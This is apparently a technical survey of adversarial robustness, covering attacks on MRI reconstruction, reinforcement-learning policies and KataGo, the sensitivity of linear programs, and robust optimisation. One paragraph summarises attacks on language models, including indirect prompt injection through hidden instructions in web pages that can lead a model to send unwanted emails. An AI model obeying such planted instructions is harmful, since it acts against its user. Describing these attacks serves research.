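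The result is the most direct evidence so far that a model can be fragile without training. It is also close to the case of a linear program, since ℓ₁-minimisation is an optimisation problem and the attacker alters its data. However, ten scans are a small sample, and an 8% change is not tiny. Darestani and colleagues warn against ranking the four methods by their losses, because the search may have found the worst perturbation for one method and missed it for another. They add that an MRI scanner is a closed system that normally has no attacker. Such attacks test the worst case, which might resemble the effects of a faulty coil or a restless patient.

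In a larger study, *Solving Inverse Problems With Deep Neural Networks*, Genzel, Macdonald and März (2020) found networks at least as robust as total-variation minimisation in every setting they tested. They trained more than 25 networks and attacked both the networks and total-variation minimisation, using artificial signals, handwritten digits, computer-generated ellipses and real knee scans. They plotted the reconstruction error against the size of the perturbation rather than choosing a success threshold, so readers can apply their own tolerance.

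Total-variation minimisation is a demanding benchmark because, under suitable conditions, its error is provably at most a constant times the size of the noise. Adversarial noise still increased its error more than random noise of the same size did, and the gap was about as wide as for the networks. Such a guarantee rules out sudden failure but still allows the worst perturbation to do more harm than an average one.

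Genzel and colleagues suspect that these networks did so much better than those of Antun and colleagues because of differences in the training data. They added random noise to the readings during training, and they suggest that the earlier networks learned from noiseless readings. When they left the noise out, one network's error rose sharply at about 15% adversarial noise. Training noise can't be the whole explanation, however, because Antun and colleagues state that the training data for AUTOMAP did contain noise.

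At high noise levels, the networks in the ellipse experiment drew ellipses that were not in the original image. Total-variation minimisation produced the same false ellipses from the same altered readings. The attack had put the signal of an ellipse into the readings, and both methods reconstructed it. The output is wrong compared with the original image, but it is a reasonable interpretation of the altered readings. The same difficulty arises with an exact LP solver, whose answer can be correct for the altered data but wrong for the original problem.

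Some fragility comes from the measurements themselves. Suppose an image has two pixels, and the scanner reports their sum and one hundredth of their difference. The images (1, 0) and (0, 1) give the readings (1, 0.01) and (1, −0.01). The readings are only 0.02 apart, while the images are about 1.41 apart, so any method, trained or not, that reconstructs both images correctly must magnify the gap between the readings about 70 times. A method can be more stable only if it gets at least one image wrong, for example by returning (0.5, 0.5) for both.

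*Triggering hallucinations in model-based MRI reconstruction via adversarial perturbations* (Buğday, Saeys and Peck, 2026) describes theorems that relate instability to the information the scanner loses. These theorems cover many methods besides neural networks. According to them, better performance can make false details more likely.

Their own experiments show that trained networks are still vulnerable. They tried to change the readings from knee and brain scans so that U-net and VarNet would add a short white line to the centre of the image without altering the rest. To check that the changes to the readings were hard to see, they converted the original and altered readings into simple images and compared them by structural similarity, which is 1 for identical images. The score rounded to 1.00 in every case. For the networks' reconstructions, it fell to 0.68 on average for U-net on brain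 scans, but only to 0.98 for VarNet.

A short line can't account for a fall to 0.68, so the attack must often have distorted the rest of the image too. Buğday and colleagues judge success by the remaining mismatch between the attack's result and the image they wanted. This mismatch was almost always 10⁻⁸ or less, but that number means little without the units of the pixel values. They did not attack a classical method, so their results don't help decide whether networks are worse.

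That dispute remains open. The review *Deep Learning for Accelerated and Robust MRI Reconstruction* (2024) found no conclusive evidence that learned methods are more sensitive to worst-case perturbations than sparsity-based ones. The answer depends partly on what counts as damage. *Robustness and Exploration of Variational and Machine Learning Approaches to Inverse Problems* (2024) describes an attack on total-variation minimisation that changed the image noticeably by Euclidean distance but left every edge of the original in place. The attack therefore succeeded as measured by distance, but not if success requires a missing or false edge.

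### Choosing actions

A policy is a rule for choosing actions based on observations. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error a policy that earns as much reward as possible. The total reward from one run is called the return. An attacker can falsify the observations without changing the world itself. For example, a walking robot might fall over because it receives slightly wrong readings of its joint angles.

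*On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* (Li, Lv and colleagues, 2025) tested this on four simulated bodies. Hopper has one leg, Walker2d has two, HalfCheetah is a flat running figure and Ant has four legs. The budget ε limits how far the attacker can move the observation. The standard policies came from PPO, a widely used training method, and the hardened ones from BAR-PPO, the paper's own method, which trains the policy on altered observations. The table gives average returns over 50 runs, and its "worst attack" columns give the lowest return under any of six attacks.

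| Body | ε | Standard, no attack | Standard, random noise | Standard, worst attack | Hardened, no attack | Hardened, worst attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 0.075 | 3,081 | 2,923 | 79 | 3,684 | 1,340 |
| Walker2d | 0.05 | 4,662 | 4,628 | 336 | 4,732 | 2,699 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.15 | 5,048 | 4,463 | −213 | 4,837 | 3,181 |
| Ant | 0.15 | 5,381 | 5,329 | −3,107 | 5,024 | 2,825 |

Random noise reduced the standard policies' return by between 1% and 12%, while the worst attack reduced it by more than 90%. These losses are large enough to show that the attacks worked without setting a threshold for success. The hardened policies did much better, but they still lost between a third and two thirds of their return.

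As with boosted trees, a weak attack can make a policy look safe. On Walker2d, an attack that used the policy's own estimates of future reward reduced the standard return only from 4,662 to 4,584. Two attacks that trained an adversary with reinforcement learning reduced the return to 719 and 336.

How robust a policy appears also depends on how harm is measured. Li and colleagues also trained policies directly against the strongest adversary they could find, which reduced the return without an attack by 32% to 72%. On Ant, such a policy scored 1,709 normally and 1,648 under the worst attack, a loss of less than 4%. The policy trained with BAR-PPO lost 44% under attack but still scored 2,825. The first policy is far more robust if robustness is measured by the share of the return kept, but the BAR-PPO policy scores higher with and without an attack.

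If a false observation matches another real situation that calls for a different action, no policy can choose correctly in both. The theoretical part of the study therefore allows only changes that leave the best action the same, much as an altered photograph should still show a panda. The researchers say that under this condition there is a policy that is both optimal without an attack and as robust as possible. Ordinary training tends to produce a fragile policy instead.

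Attacks on game-playing programs can work without altering the program's input. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an opponent specifically to beat KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go better than any human. The opponent makes only legal moves, and KataGo receives the true board position. The opponent won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings.

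The attacker's high win rate is evidence of a weakness in KataGo because, the researchers report, the attacker does not play Go well and wins by luring KataGo into serious blunders. The same strategy also beat other superhuman Go programs without further training, and human experts learned to use it without a computer's help. Versions of KataGo adversarially trained against the attack still had the underlying vulnerability.

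The attack on KataGo is in one respect the clearest success in this section, because the rules of Go determine who has won. But it isn't strictly an adversarial example, because the attacker doesn't take an ordinary position and change it slightly. The attacker can make any legal move rather than having to stay within a perturbation budget, and may lead the game into positions unlike those KataGo normally plays. KataGo and the policies for the simulated bodies were also all trained, so these results can't show whether a decision rule made without training would have the same weakness.

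Language models raise similar problems of definition. A successful attack might make a model give dangerous instructions it should have refused to give or, if the model can act through other software, send an email its user never wanted to send. The 2025 taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues covers both direct attacks, in which the user writes the hostile prompt, and indirect ones, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document that the model reads while working for someone else. Some attacks add a short string to an ordinary request, which resembles a small perturbation, but many others replace the whole request or add pages of text, with no requirement that the change be small. Measuring success also requires judging whether the answer is harmful, so two studies of the same model can report different success rates because their judges apply different standards.

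## How much can a small change in its data alter a linear program's solution?

A linear program's data are the cost vector w and the constraint data A and b. A small change to w can switch the solution to a very different plan, but the loss in the true objective stays in proportion to the change, whereas a small change to A or b can produce a plan that is impossible to carry out. Both results follow from short calculations, because a linear program's solution map is much easier to analyse exactly than a deep network.

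### When the solution jumps

Each vertex of the feasible region is optimal for some set of cost vectors. An exact solver keeps returning the same vertex while the cost vector w stays inside that set, and switches to another vertex once w leaves it. *Approximating the Stability Region for Binary Mixed-Integer Programs* (Kılınç-Karzan, Toriello and colleagues, 2009) calls this set the solution's stability region. Doubling every cost leaves the ranking of feasible solutions unchanged, so only the size of a change relative to the costs matters. An ε of 0.005 is small for costs between 0 and 1 but large for costs around 0.001.

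The solution map is therefore piecewise constant, like the output of a decision tree, and its gradient is zero wherever it exists. A gradient-based attack has to smooth the map first, but finding the smallest change that switches the solution doesn't require a gradient.

Suppose the LP maximises, and v∗ is the only optimal vertex for the true cost vector w. An attacker adds a perturbation η that changes each cost by at most ε. Writing w·v for the objective value of a vertex v, another vertex v ties with v∗ when (w + η)·v = (w + η)·v∗, which rearranges to

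η·(v − v∗) = w·v∗ − w·v

The right side is the gap between the two vertices, the amount by which v is worse under the true costs. To make the left side as large as possible, the attacker raises a cost by ε wherever v has the larger entry and lowers it by ε wherever v∗ does. The left side then equals ε‖v − v∗‖₁, where ‖v − v∗‖₁ is the L1 distance, the sum of the absolute differences between the entries. The smallest budget that produces a tie is therefore

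ε = (w·v∗ − w·v) / ‖v − v∗‖₁

The smallest change that can threaten v∗ is the lowest value of this ratio over all the other vertices. The attacker can change the solution with any budget above this value, but not with one below it. For a minimisation LP, the gap is w·v − w·v∗ and the rest is the same.

In the bakery example, where w is (3, 2), the best plan (3, 1) earns 11 and the plan (0, 4) earns 8. The gap is 3 and the L1 distance between the plans is 3 + 3 = 6, so they tie when each price changes by 3/6 = 0.5, with bread falling to 2.5 and rolls rising to 2.5. These are changes of 17% for bread and 25% for rolls, so this LP is not fragile.

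The result is different when the scores are closer. Suppose a planner must choose two of four people, whose scores are 0.90 for Ana, 0.70 for Ben, 0.69 for Cleo and 0.20 for Dan. The LP has one variable for each person, between 0 and 1, and the four variables must add up to 2. It maximises the total score of the people chosen. Its vertices are the six possible pairs, and the best is Ana and Ben, with a total of 1.60.

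| Other pair | True total | Gap | L1 distance from Ana and Ben | Change per score for a tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana and Cleo | 1.59 | 0.01 | 2 | 0.005 |
| Ben and Cleo | 1.39 | 0.21 | 2 | 0.105 |
| Cleo and Dan | 0.89 | 0.71 | 4 | 0.1775 |
| Ana and Dan | 1.10 | 0.50 | 2 | 0.25 |
| Ben and Dan | 0.90 | 0.70 | 2 | 0.35 |

An attacker can replace Ben with Cleo by changing their scores by just over 0.005 each, lowering Ben's to just under 0.695 and raising Cleo's to just above it. If random error instead moves every score by an amount between −0.006 and 0.006, Cleo overtakes Ben only about 1.4% of the time, while an attacker who can change each score by up to 0.006 always succeeds.

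The advantage of an adversarial change over random noise grows with the number of entries in which two solutions differ. Suppose two routes have 100 links each and no link in common, and one is 100 km long and the other 101 km. The L1 distance between them is 200, so they tie if each link of the shorter route grows by 1/200 of a kilometre, or 5 metres, and each link of the longer route shrinks by the same amount. If each link instead changes by 5 metres in a random direction, the difference between the routes typically changes by only about 70 metres of the 1,000 needed for a tie.

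This is the same calculation as for a linear classifier. An LP with input w chooses the vertex v with the highest weighted sum w·v, just as a linear classifier with many labels chooses the label with the highest score. The vertices correspond to the labels, and their coordinates to the learned weights. As with classifiers, a large problem isn't fragile merely because of its size, since the gap between the best two routes may grow in proportion to the number of links.

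The formula was already in use for a different purpose. *Active Learning For Contextual Linear Optimization* (Liu, Grigas and colleagues, 2023) gives a version for any norm. If the budget limits the Euclidean length of the change, for instance, the formula divides the gap by the Euclidean distance between the vertices. The paper credits this version to El Balghiti and colleagues (2022), who named the quantity the distance to degeneracy.

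Liu and colleagues study predict-then-optimise, in which a learned model predicts the cost vector and solving an LP then gives the decision. Collecting true costs for training can be expensive, for example when a retailer has to survey customers. Their algorithm therefore collects the true costs only when the predicted cost vector lies close to the edge of a region, where a small error could change the decision. They also prove that if the distance between two cost vectors is less than the distance to degeneracy of either one, the solver returns the same decision for both.

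Liu and colleagues show that it is enough to compare v∗ with its adjacent vertices, those joined to it by an edge of the feasible region. Checking every vertex would often be impractical. For example, an assignment problem with 20 workers has about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ possible matchings. Problems whose variables must be whole numbers are harder, since an exact description of a stability region may need exponentially many inequalities, so Kılıç-Karzan and colleagues approximate the region from inside and outside.

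### What the jump costs

The attacker's power to move the solution also limits the harm to the objective. Let v′ be the vertex that the solver returns for the altered costs w + η. Since v′ is optimal for those costs, (w + η)·v′ is at least (w + η)·v∗. Rearranging gives

w·v∗ − w·v′ ≤ η·(v′ − v∗) ≤ ε‖v′ − v∗‖₁

The left side is the regret, the loss in true objective value from acting on false data. It can't exceed the budget times the L1 distance the solution moved.

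In the four-person example, replacing Ben with Cleo lowers the true total only from 1.60 to 1.59. In general, when an LP chooses k people, two choices differ by at most 2k, so the regret is at most 2ε per person chosen. In the route example, the traveller who takes the wrong road drives 101 km instead of 100. The bakery loses more because it takes a larger change in the data to alter its plan. Just above ε = 0.5, its true earnings fall from 11 to 8, which is the largest loss the bound allows.

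A similar bound holds when the changes are limited by percentage. Suppose an LP minimises total cost, with positive unit costs and quantities that can't be negative, and an attacker can change each unit cost by at most 1%. At the true costs, the plan chosen using the altered costs is then at most 1.01/0.99 times as expensive as the best plan, or about 2% more.

A linear program's solver compares solutions by the value the planner cares about, so an attacker who can change the data only slightly can switch the solution only to one that is nearly as good by that measure. Image classifiers lack this protection. The scores for "panda" and "dog" can be close even though the animals are very different, so a classifier can make a serious mistake as soon as the scores cross.

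However, the bound covers only the objective. Ben loses his place completely, even though the total barely changes. If Ben and Cleo also differ in some way that the LP leaves out, the bound does not limit how much the solution changes in that respect.

### Choosing the new solution in advance

An attacker may want one particular solution rather than just a different one. The tie formula can underestimate the change this requires. In the table, Cleo and Dan tie with Ana and Ben at a change of 0.1775 per score. But the scores are then 0.7225 for Ana, 0.5225 for Ben, 0.8675 for Cleo and 0.3775 for Dan, so the solver chooses Ana and Cleo. Cleo and Dan become optimal only when Dan's score reaches Ana's, which takes a change of 0.35 per score.

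Ahuja and Orlin solve this problem for LPs in general in *Inverse Optimization* (2001). Given a cost vector c and a feasible solution x⁰, they find the cost vector d closest to c that makes x⁰ optimal. They measure closeness by either the total change to the costs or the largest change to any single cost, as in the fast gradient sign method.

The method depends on a test of optimality. A plan is optimal if every direction that would improve the objective runs into a constraint that the plan already meets exactly. For the bakery to bake 4 trays of rolls and no bread, the constraints it meets exactly are the oven's limit, x₁ + x₂ ≤ 4, and x₁ ≥ 0. The test then requires d to have the form

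d = (π − λ, π), with π ≥ 0 and λ ≥ 0

Here π is the value of one more oven space, and λ is what the bakery would lose by baking a tray of bread instead of a tray of rolls. So rolls must earn at least as much as bread and must not lose money. The closest d to (3, 2) that meets these conditions is (2.5, 2.5), which agrees with the tie formula.

These conditions are linear in d, π and λ, and so is the distance from c after a standard rewriting of the absolute values. The search for the smallest change is therefore an LP. Ahuja and Orlin show that, for shortest paths and assignments, minimising the total change reduces to another problem of the same kind. In the four-person example, the smallest total change that makes Cleo and Dan optimal equals the gap between the pairs, 0.71. One way is to change Ana, Ben and Dan by 0.21, 0.01 and 0.49, which brings each to 0.69 and creates a tie.

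The applications Ahuja and Orlin list are benign. Geologists observe when seismic waves arrive at their stations, assume the waves took the fastest path, and adjust their estimates of the travel times until the observed path is the fastest. A transport planner sets tolls so that drivers who each choose their own cheapest route produce the traffic pattern with the lowest total cost. Mathematically, though, the planner acts like a targeted attacker, changing the costs as little as possible so that other people's optimisation produces a chosen result.

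*Inverse Mixed Integer Optimization* (2025) describes inverse optimisation as an active field and traces its origin to Ahuja and Orlin's paper. Ahuja and Orlin credit Burton and Toint's 1992 work on shortest paths with starting the interest among mathematicians who study optimisation. Other researchers have used inverse optimisation to find how much error a solution can tolerate. Roland (2012) used it to compute a solution's stability radius, the largest adjustment to the objective coefficients under which the solution remains a best compromise between several objectives.

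### When the error is in the constraints

The bound on regret assumes that only the cost vector changes. If the attacker changes the constraint data, regret can be negative even when the attack does harm. Suppose the attacker tells the bakery it has flour for 3.1 trays of bread when it has enough for only 3. The solver recommends 3.1 trays of bread and 0.9 of rolls, which would earn 11.1. That is more than the true optimum of 11, but the bakery can't carry out the plan. The plan violates the real flour constraint, and the objective value doesn't reflect that. A false constraint can also leave no feasible plan at all, which is the aim of some attacks on power-grid software.

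Consider one constraint, a·x ≥ b, and a plan x that satisfies it. If every coefficient may be wrong by a fraction δ of its value, the left side can fall by as much as

δ(|a₁x₁| + |a₂x₂| + … + |aₙxₙ|)

The terms in a constraint can be many times larger than its right-hand side, b, if they nearly cancel. A small percentage error in one term can then violate the constraint by a large fraction of b. Suppose a factory plans to make 1,000 tonnes of an ingredient, use 999 and keep the required reserve of at least 1. If the yield is 0.1% lower than expected, the factory makes 1 tonne less and misses the reserve requirement by 100%.

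Optimisation makes the problem worse because it rarely leaves a margin. The optimal solution is usually at a vertex, where some of the constraints hold exactly, so any error in the wrong direction violates them. A less profitable plan well inside the feasible region would often be safer.

*Robust Optimization* (Ben-Tal, El Ghaoui and Nemirovski, 2009) gives an example from PILOT4, an LP with 1,000 variables and 410 constraints in NETLIB, a public collection of test problems. One constraint requires a weighted sum of variables to be at least 23.387405. Coefficients in this constraint such as −8.598819 and −15.79081 probably describe some technical process, and nobody is likely to know them beyond three or four digits.

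At the solution that a commercial solver returned, the terms with uncertain coefficients add up to about −104,935, and one term with an exact coefficient of 1 adds about 104,958. Their sum barely meets the requirement. An error of 0.1% in the uncertain coefficients can lower it by about 104.9, or about 450% of the right-hand side. An earlier survey, *Robust optimization* (Ben-Tal and Nemirovski, 2002), attributes the 450% to errors of 0.01%, but 0.1% matches the coefficients and solution values printed in the book. With errors of 0.01%, the worst violation would be about 45%.

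Ben-Tal and colleagues also ran 1,000 trials in which they changed the uncertain coefficients at random, independently and by up to 0.1%. The plan violated the constraint in half of the trials, and by more than 150% of the right-hand side in 18% of them. An attacker who chose the errors could therefore do about three times as much damage as random errors do fairly often. The difference is small because only seven uncertain terms matter in this constraint, and one of them accounts for about half of their total. Random errors in so few terms don't cancel nearly as well as errors in thousands of pixels.

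The 450% figure also depends on what the violation is compared with. A shortfall of 105 is large next to a requirement of 23, but only 0.1% of the quantities on either side of the balance. Whether it ruins the plan depends on how strict the constraint is. In *Robust Solutions of Uncertain Linear Programs*, Ben-Tal and Nemirovski describe a chemical plant that breaks raw materials into components and recombines them. The plant can't use more of a component than it has produced, so even a small violation makes the plan unworkable. A firm that can buy the missing amount from a supplier would only have to pay a little more.

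Linear programs other than PILOT4 are also sensitive to small changes in their data. In *Robust solutions of Linear Programming problems contaminated with uncertain data*, Ben-Tal and Nemirovski (2000) examined 90 NETLIB problems. They treated every coefficient in an equality constraint as exact, as well as simple coefficients such as whole numbers and fractions with small denominators. They then changed the other coefficients at random by up to 0.01%.

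In 13 of the 90 problems, the original solution violated at least one constraint by more than 50% of its right-hand side. In 6 of those 13 the violation exceeded 100%, and in PILOT4 it reached 210,000%, which must come from a different constraint from the one above. These percentages become very large when the right-hand side is close to zero, so they are a better guide to how common the problem is than to how serious it would be in practice.

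The NETLIB study predates the term "adversarial example" by 13 years and examined error rather than attack. Ben-Tal and colleagues attribute uncertain data mainly to inaccurate measurements and estimates, and to solutions that nobody can implement exactly. The random trials may therefore understate the effect of deliberate changes to the data.

Another difference is that an attacker would falsify the data before the solver runs, and so would have to predict which plan the solver will choose in response. In these studies, the solver works with the recorded data, and the true data turn out to be slightly different. Either way, the planner ends up with a plan that is optimal for slightly false data.

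### An antenna that works only on paper

The antenna study in the 2002 survey is harder to dismiss as a matter of percentages. An engineer combines 40 concentric rings into one antenna and chooses a weight xⱼ for each. The antenna's response at an angle θ above the horizontal is the weighted sum

D(θ) = x₁D₁(θ) + x₂D₂(θ) + … + x₄₀D₄₀(θ)

where Dⱼ(θ) is the response of ring j alone. The design must keep D(θ) between 0.9 and 1 for angles from 77° to 90°, the directions in which the antenna is meant to work. Subject to that, the LP minimises the sidelobe level, the largest absolute response between 0° and 70°. Checking the response at a finite list of angles makes all of these conditions linear.

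With exact weights, the best design has a sidelobe level of 0.018. But the weights are settings of physical devices, which nobody can build perfectly. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski multiplied each weight by a random factor between 0.999 and 1.001 and recalculated the response. In 100 trials, the sidelobe level ranged from 97 to 536. The response in the intended directions also missed its limits by as much as 1,338, so the antenna would be useless.

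An error in a weight has the same effect as an equal percentage error in all the coefficients that multiply it, so this is also a case of inexact constraint data. As in PILOT4, the solution is sensitive because large terms nearly cancel. Errors of 0.1% in the weights can shift the response by at most 0.1% of the sum of the absolute values |xⱼDⱼ(θ)|. A sidelobe level of 536 therefore requires that sum to exceed 500,000 at some angle, although the signed terms cancel to within 0.018 in the perfect design.

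The design also fails when the engineer uses a nonlinear objective, minimising a least-squares distance from an ideal response, so that the problem is no longer an LP. The distance was 0.014 without errors and between 0.17 and 0.89 with errors of 0.1%.

### Robust counterparts

The usual remedy is to solve a different problem, called the robust counterpart. The planner first states a set U of data values that might be true, called the uncertainty set. For an LP that minimises c·x subject to Ax ≤ b, the robust counterpart is

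minimise t subject to c·x ≤ t and Ax ≤ b for every (c, A, b) in U

A solution must satisfy the constraints for all data in U, and t is its worst objective value over U. Although U usually contains infinitely many data values, each with its own constraints, for many uncertainty sets a short formula can replace all of these constraints.

Suppose each coefficient of a constraint a·x ≤ b may be off by up to ε, independently of the others. As with a linear classifier's score, the left side can rise by at most ε‖x‖₁, so the constraint holds for all possible errors exactly when

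a·x + ε‖x‖₁ ≤ b

In the interval model, the planner calculates the worst attack on the constraint and chooses a solution that still satisfies the constraint under that attack. The robust counterpart is still a linear program. A. L. Soyster studied such problems as early as 1973.

The interval model prepares for the case in which every error is as bad as possible at once. If the errors are random and independent, that almost never happens. The ellipsoidal model therefore uses a smaller margin:

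a·x + Ω√(σ₁²x₁² + … + σₙ²xₙ²) ≤ b

Here σⱼ is the typical size of the error in coefficient j, the square root is the typical size of the combined error, and Ω is a safety factor the planner chooses. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the probability of a violation is at most e^(−Ω²/2), so Ω = 5.24 limits it to about one in a million. The resulting problem is no longer an LP, but solvers can still handle large cases efficiently.

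Ben-Tal and Nemirovski redesigned the antenna with each model, allowing for errors of 0.1%. The table gives the sidelobe levels of the three designs. The levels with errors are ranges over 100 random trials.

| Design | No errors | Errors up to 0.1% | Errors up to 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original LP | 0.018 | 97 to 536 | 2,469 to 11,552 |
| Ellipsoidal robust counterpart | 0.065 | 0.0653 to 0.0657 | 0.0657 to 0.0712 |
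| Interval robust counterpart | 0.110 | 0.1095 to 0.1099 | 0.1077 to 0.1151 |

On paper, the sidelobe level of the robust design is 3.6 times the original with the ellipsoidal model and about 6 times the original with the interval model, but the original level of 0.018 was never achievable with real components. Both robust designs also tolerated errors 20 times as large as those they allowed for, although with 2% errors the ellipsoidal design missed its limits by up to 0.009. Robustness had a much smaller effect on the NETLIB problems, where protecting against errors of 0.1% worsened no problem's objective by more than 1%.

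The ellipsoidal design worsens the objective less than the interval one, but this advantage depends on the errors being independent. An attacker would coordinate the errors, and the trials didn't cover that case because they used random ones. Of the two, only the interval model offers a guarantee against an attacker who can change every coefficient by the full 0.1%.

Sometimes no robust solution exists. In *Robust Solutions of Uncertain Linear Programs*, Ben-Tal and Nemirovski construct a set of LPs with two variables in which two uncertain coefficients always add up to 2. Every LP in the set has a solution, which is (1, 0) when the first coefficient is at least 1 and (0, 1) otherwise. But no single point satisfies the constraints of every LP, so the robust counterpart is infeasible. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski prove that this can't happen if the data of each constraint vary independently and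 the feasible regions all lie within a common bounded set. The robust optimum is then no worse than the optimum for the worst data in the set.

Robust counterparts protect the value of a plan and its feasibility, but they don't stop the solution from switching. If the planner in the four-person example knows that each score may be wrong by up to 0.006, the robust counterpart subtracts 2 × 0.006 = 0.012 from the total of every pair. This guarantees that the true total is at most 0.012 below the one the planner calculated. But the ranking of the pairs stays the same, so a planner who receives the falsified scores still chooses Cleo over Ben.

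## What happens when the recipe for attacking a classifier is applied to a linear program?

Zečević and colleagues came to linear programs from attacks on image classifiers, not from errors in data. They tried to translate the standard attack to an LP symbol by symbol. The mathematics carries over, but they concluded that the result isn't yet an adversarial example, and they turned to hidden confounders to supply what was missing.

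### The paper and its hypothesis

The preprint first appeared as *Intriguing Parameters of Structural Causal Models* (Zecevic, Dhami and Kersting, 2021), a title that echoes Szegedy and colleagues' *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. It later became *Can Linear Programs Have Adversarial Examples?*, and the journal *Machine Learning* published the final version online in January 2024 as *Structural causal models reveal confounder bias in linear program modelling*. The attacks, called "hidden measure attacks" in one draft, became "hidden confounder attacks" in the published paper.

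The first part of the hypothesis in the journal version is that adversarial examples also affect mathematical programs, meaning optimisation problems in general, of which LPs are the simplest class. The second part is that adversarial examples are a property of how a problem is specified, and not in themselves a property of classification or of deep models' ability to represent complicated functions.

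For an exact solver, the second part is nearly true by definition. The cost vector and the constraints determine the solution, apart from ties, so two exact solvers given the same LP have the same weak points. But the task and the data don't determine which classifier training produces. Boosted trees and an RBF support vector machine trained on the same digits differed widely in how large a change it took to fool them. A successful attack on an LP would therefore show that the phenomenon doesn't require depth or learning, but it wouldn't show that the problem specification makes deep networks vulnerable.

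Earlier research on adversarial examples used optimisation as a tool for attacking or checking classifiers. Zečević and colleagues cite work by Tjeng and colleagues that uses mixed-integer programs to verify that a network resists attack, and work by Zhou and colleagues (2020) that uses LPs to generate adversarial examples. The attack on tree ensembles by Kantchelian and colleagues is another example. Zečević and colleagues instead attack the program itself, and they believe they are the first to investigate this thoroughly. They may be right about the comparison with adversarial examples, but Ben-Tal and Nemirovski had shown two decades earlier how badly small data errors can damage an LP's solution. The journal version cites neither their work nor Ahuja and Orlin's.

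### The naive mapping

Zečević and colleagues call their first attempt a naive mapping and illustrate it with linear assignment. The table therefore applies it to the two workers from the introduction, one with scores of 5 and 4 and the other with 4 and 2.

| Attack on a classifier | Attack on an LP | Two-worker example |
|---|---|---|
| Input x | Cost vector w | 5, 4, 4, 2 |
| Altered input x + η | Altered cost vector ŵ | 5.3, 3.7, 3.7, 2.3 |
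| Network f | Solver x∗(·) | Any exact LP solver |
| Label y | Original solution x∗(w) | First worker on the second task, second worker on the first |
| Loss J | Distance F between solutions | Number of entries that differ |

With the original scores, the solver returns this matching because its total is 8 and the other matching's is 7. Altering the scores changes the totals to 7.4 and 7.6, so the solver returns the other matching instead. All four entries of the solution change, so the distance F is 4. F is the Hamming distance, the number of entries that differ, which Zečević and colleagues suggest for assignment problems.

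The fourth row of the table does not show that y comes from different sources in the two attacks. When Goodfellow and colleagues attack a network, y is the correct label, which comes from outside the network. In the LP version, y is the solver's answer to the original data. Unlike a high loss J, which means that the network is wrong, a high distance F means only that the solver's answer has changed.

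### Getting a gradient out of a solver

The solution map is piecewise constant, so its gradient gives an attack no direction in which to change the input. Suppose Ben scores 0.70 and Cleo scores 0.69, and they compete for one place. If Cleo's score rises by 0.001, Ben still gets the place, so the distance F and its gradient both stay at zero.

Zečević and colleagues get around this with a differentiable perturbed optimiser, which Berthet and colleagues described in *Learning with Differentiable Perturbed Optimizers* (2020). It adds random noise to the cost vector, solves the LP, and averages the solution over the noise:

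x̄(w) = E[x∗(w + σz)]

Here z is a list of random numbers, one for each cost, σ sets the size of the noise, and E is the average over all draws of z. The noise must have a smooth probability density that is positive everywhere, as the normal distribution does.

In the example, let z be normally distributed and σ be 0.5, the value Zečević and colleagues used for their vaccination problem. This noise is much larger than the gap of 0.01, so Ben comes out ahead in only 50.6% of draws. The averaged solution gives Ben 0.506 of the place and Cleo 0.494. Nobody could carry out that plan, but unlike the exact solution it changes smoothly with the scores.

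When the noise is normal, there is a simple formula for the rate at which entry i of the averaged solution changes with cost j:

∂x̄ᵢ/∂wⱼ = E[x∗ᵢ(w + σz) · zⱼ] / σ

The formula follows from the distribution of the noisy cost vector u = w + σz. The solver's answer to a particular u doesn't depend on w, so changing w only changes how likely each value of u is. The probability density of u is proportional to exp(−‖u − w‖²/2σ²), and its derivative with respect to wⱼ is the density times the factor (uⱼ − wⱼ)/σ² = zⱼ/σ. Multiplying the solver's answers by that factor and averaging gives the formula.

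In practice, a computer draws z repeatedly, solves the LP for each draw, and averages the products. If the solution tends to include item i when the noise in cost j is high, the estimate is positive. For Ben's share of the place and his score, the exact value is about 0.56, so raising his score by 0.01 would raise his share by about 0.0056.

The attack then takes one step:

ŵ = w + ε∇F

Here F is the distance between the exact original solution and the averaged solution for the altered costs. Using an exact solution on one side matters because, if both were averages, the distance would start at its minimum of zero and the gradient would give the attacker no direction to follow.

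For Ben and Cleo, the average number of differing entries is 2 × (1 − 0.506), or 0.99. Its gradient is −1.13 with respect to Ben's score and +1.13 with respect to Cleo's. With ε = 0.01, the same value as in the vaccination problem, Ben's score falls to 0.689 and Cleo's rises to 0.701. Given these scores, an exact solver gives the place to Cleo.

The step differs from the fast gradient sign method only in that Zečević and colleagues don't take the sign of the gradient. This makes ε a step size, not a limit on how far each cost can move. In the example, both scores moved by 0.0113, although ε was 0.01. To see how small the attack is, one has to look at the resulting ŵ.

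If σ were 0.001, the noise would almost never put Cleo ahead, and the gradient would again be practically zero. A larger σ avoids this but makes the estimate less precise. Zečević and colleagues used 15 draws for the vaccination problem. In the two-person example, 15 draws would give only a rough estimate of the gradient, but the resulting step would still switch the solution in more than nine out of ten attempts.

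Other methods obtain a gradient from an optimisation problem's Karush-Kuhn-Tucker conditions, the equations and inequalities that an optimal solution satisfies. These methods require knowledge of the particular kind of problem. The noise method needs only a solver that returns an answer for each cost vector, so Zečević and colleagues expect it to work for many other mathematical programs.

They also conjecture that any differentiable perturbed optimiser is open to their kind of attack. But averaging also makes an optimiser more stable. When the attack makes the exact solver give the place to Cleo instead of Ben, Ben's share of the averaged solution only falls from 50.6% to 49.3%. With less noise, the averaged solution would switch more sharply. At the noise level used here, the smoothed optimiser helps guide the attacker, but the damage occurs in the exact solver.

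### How close is the mapping?

Most classifiers already contain a small LP. A network for K labels computes a score sₖ for each label and chooses the highest, which is the same as solving

maximise s₁x₁ + … + s_Kx_K subject to x₁ + … + x_K = 1 and every xₖ ≥ 0

The feasible region is called the probability simplex, because its points are all the ways to divide a probability of 1 among the labels. Each vertex assigns 1 to one label and 0 to the rest. If the scores are 2.1 for "panda", 1.9 for "gibbon" and 0.3 for "dog", the solution is (1, 0, 0), so the label is "panda".

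The smoothing has a counterpart as well. Zečević and colleagues trace differentiable perturbed optimisers back to the statistician Emil Gumbel, whose name is attached to a particular skewed distribution. If the noise in this LP follows a standard Gumbel distribution, the averaged solution is exactly the softmax, the formula that most classifiers use to turn scores into probabilities:

x̄ₖ = exp(sₖ) / (exp(s₁) + … + exp(s_K))

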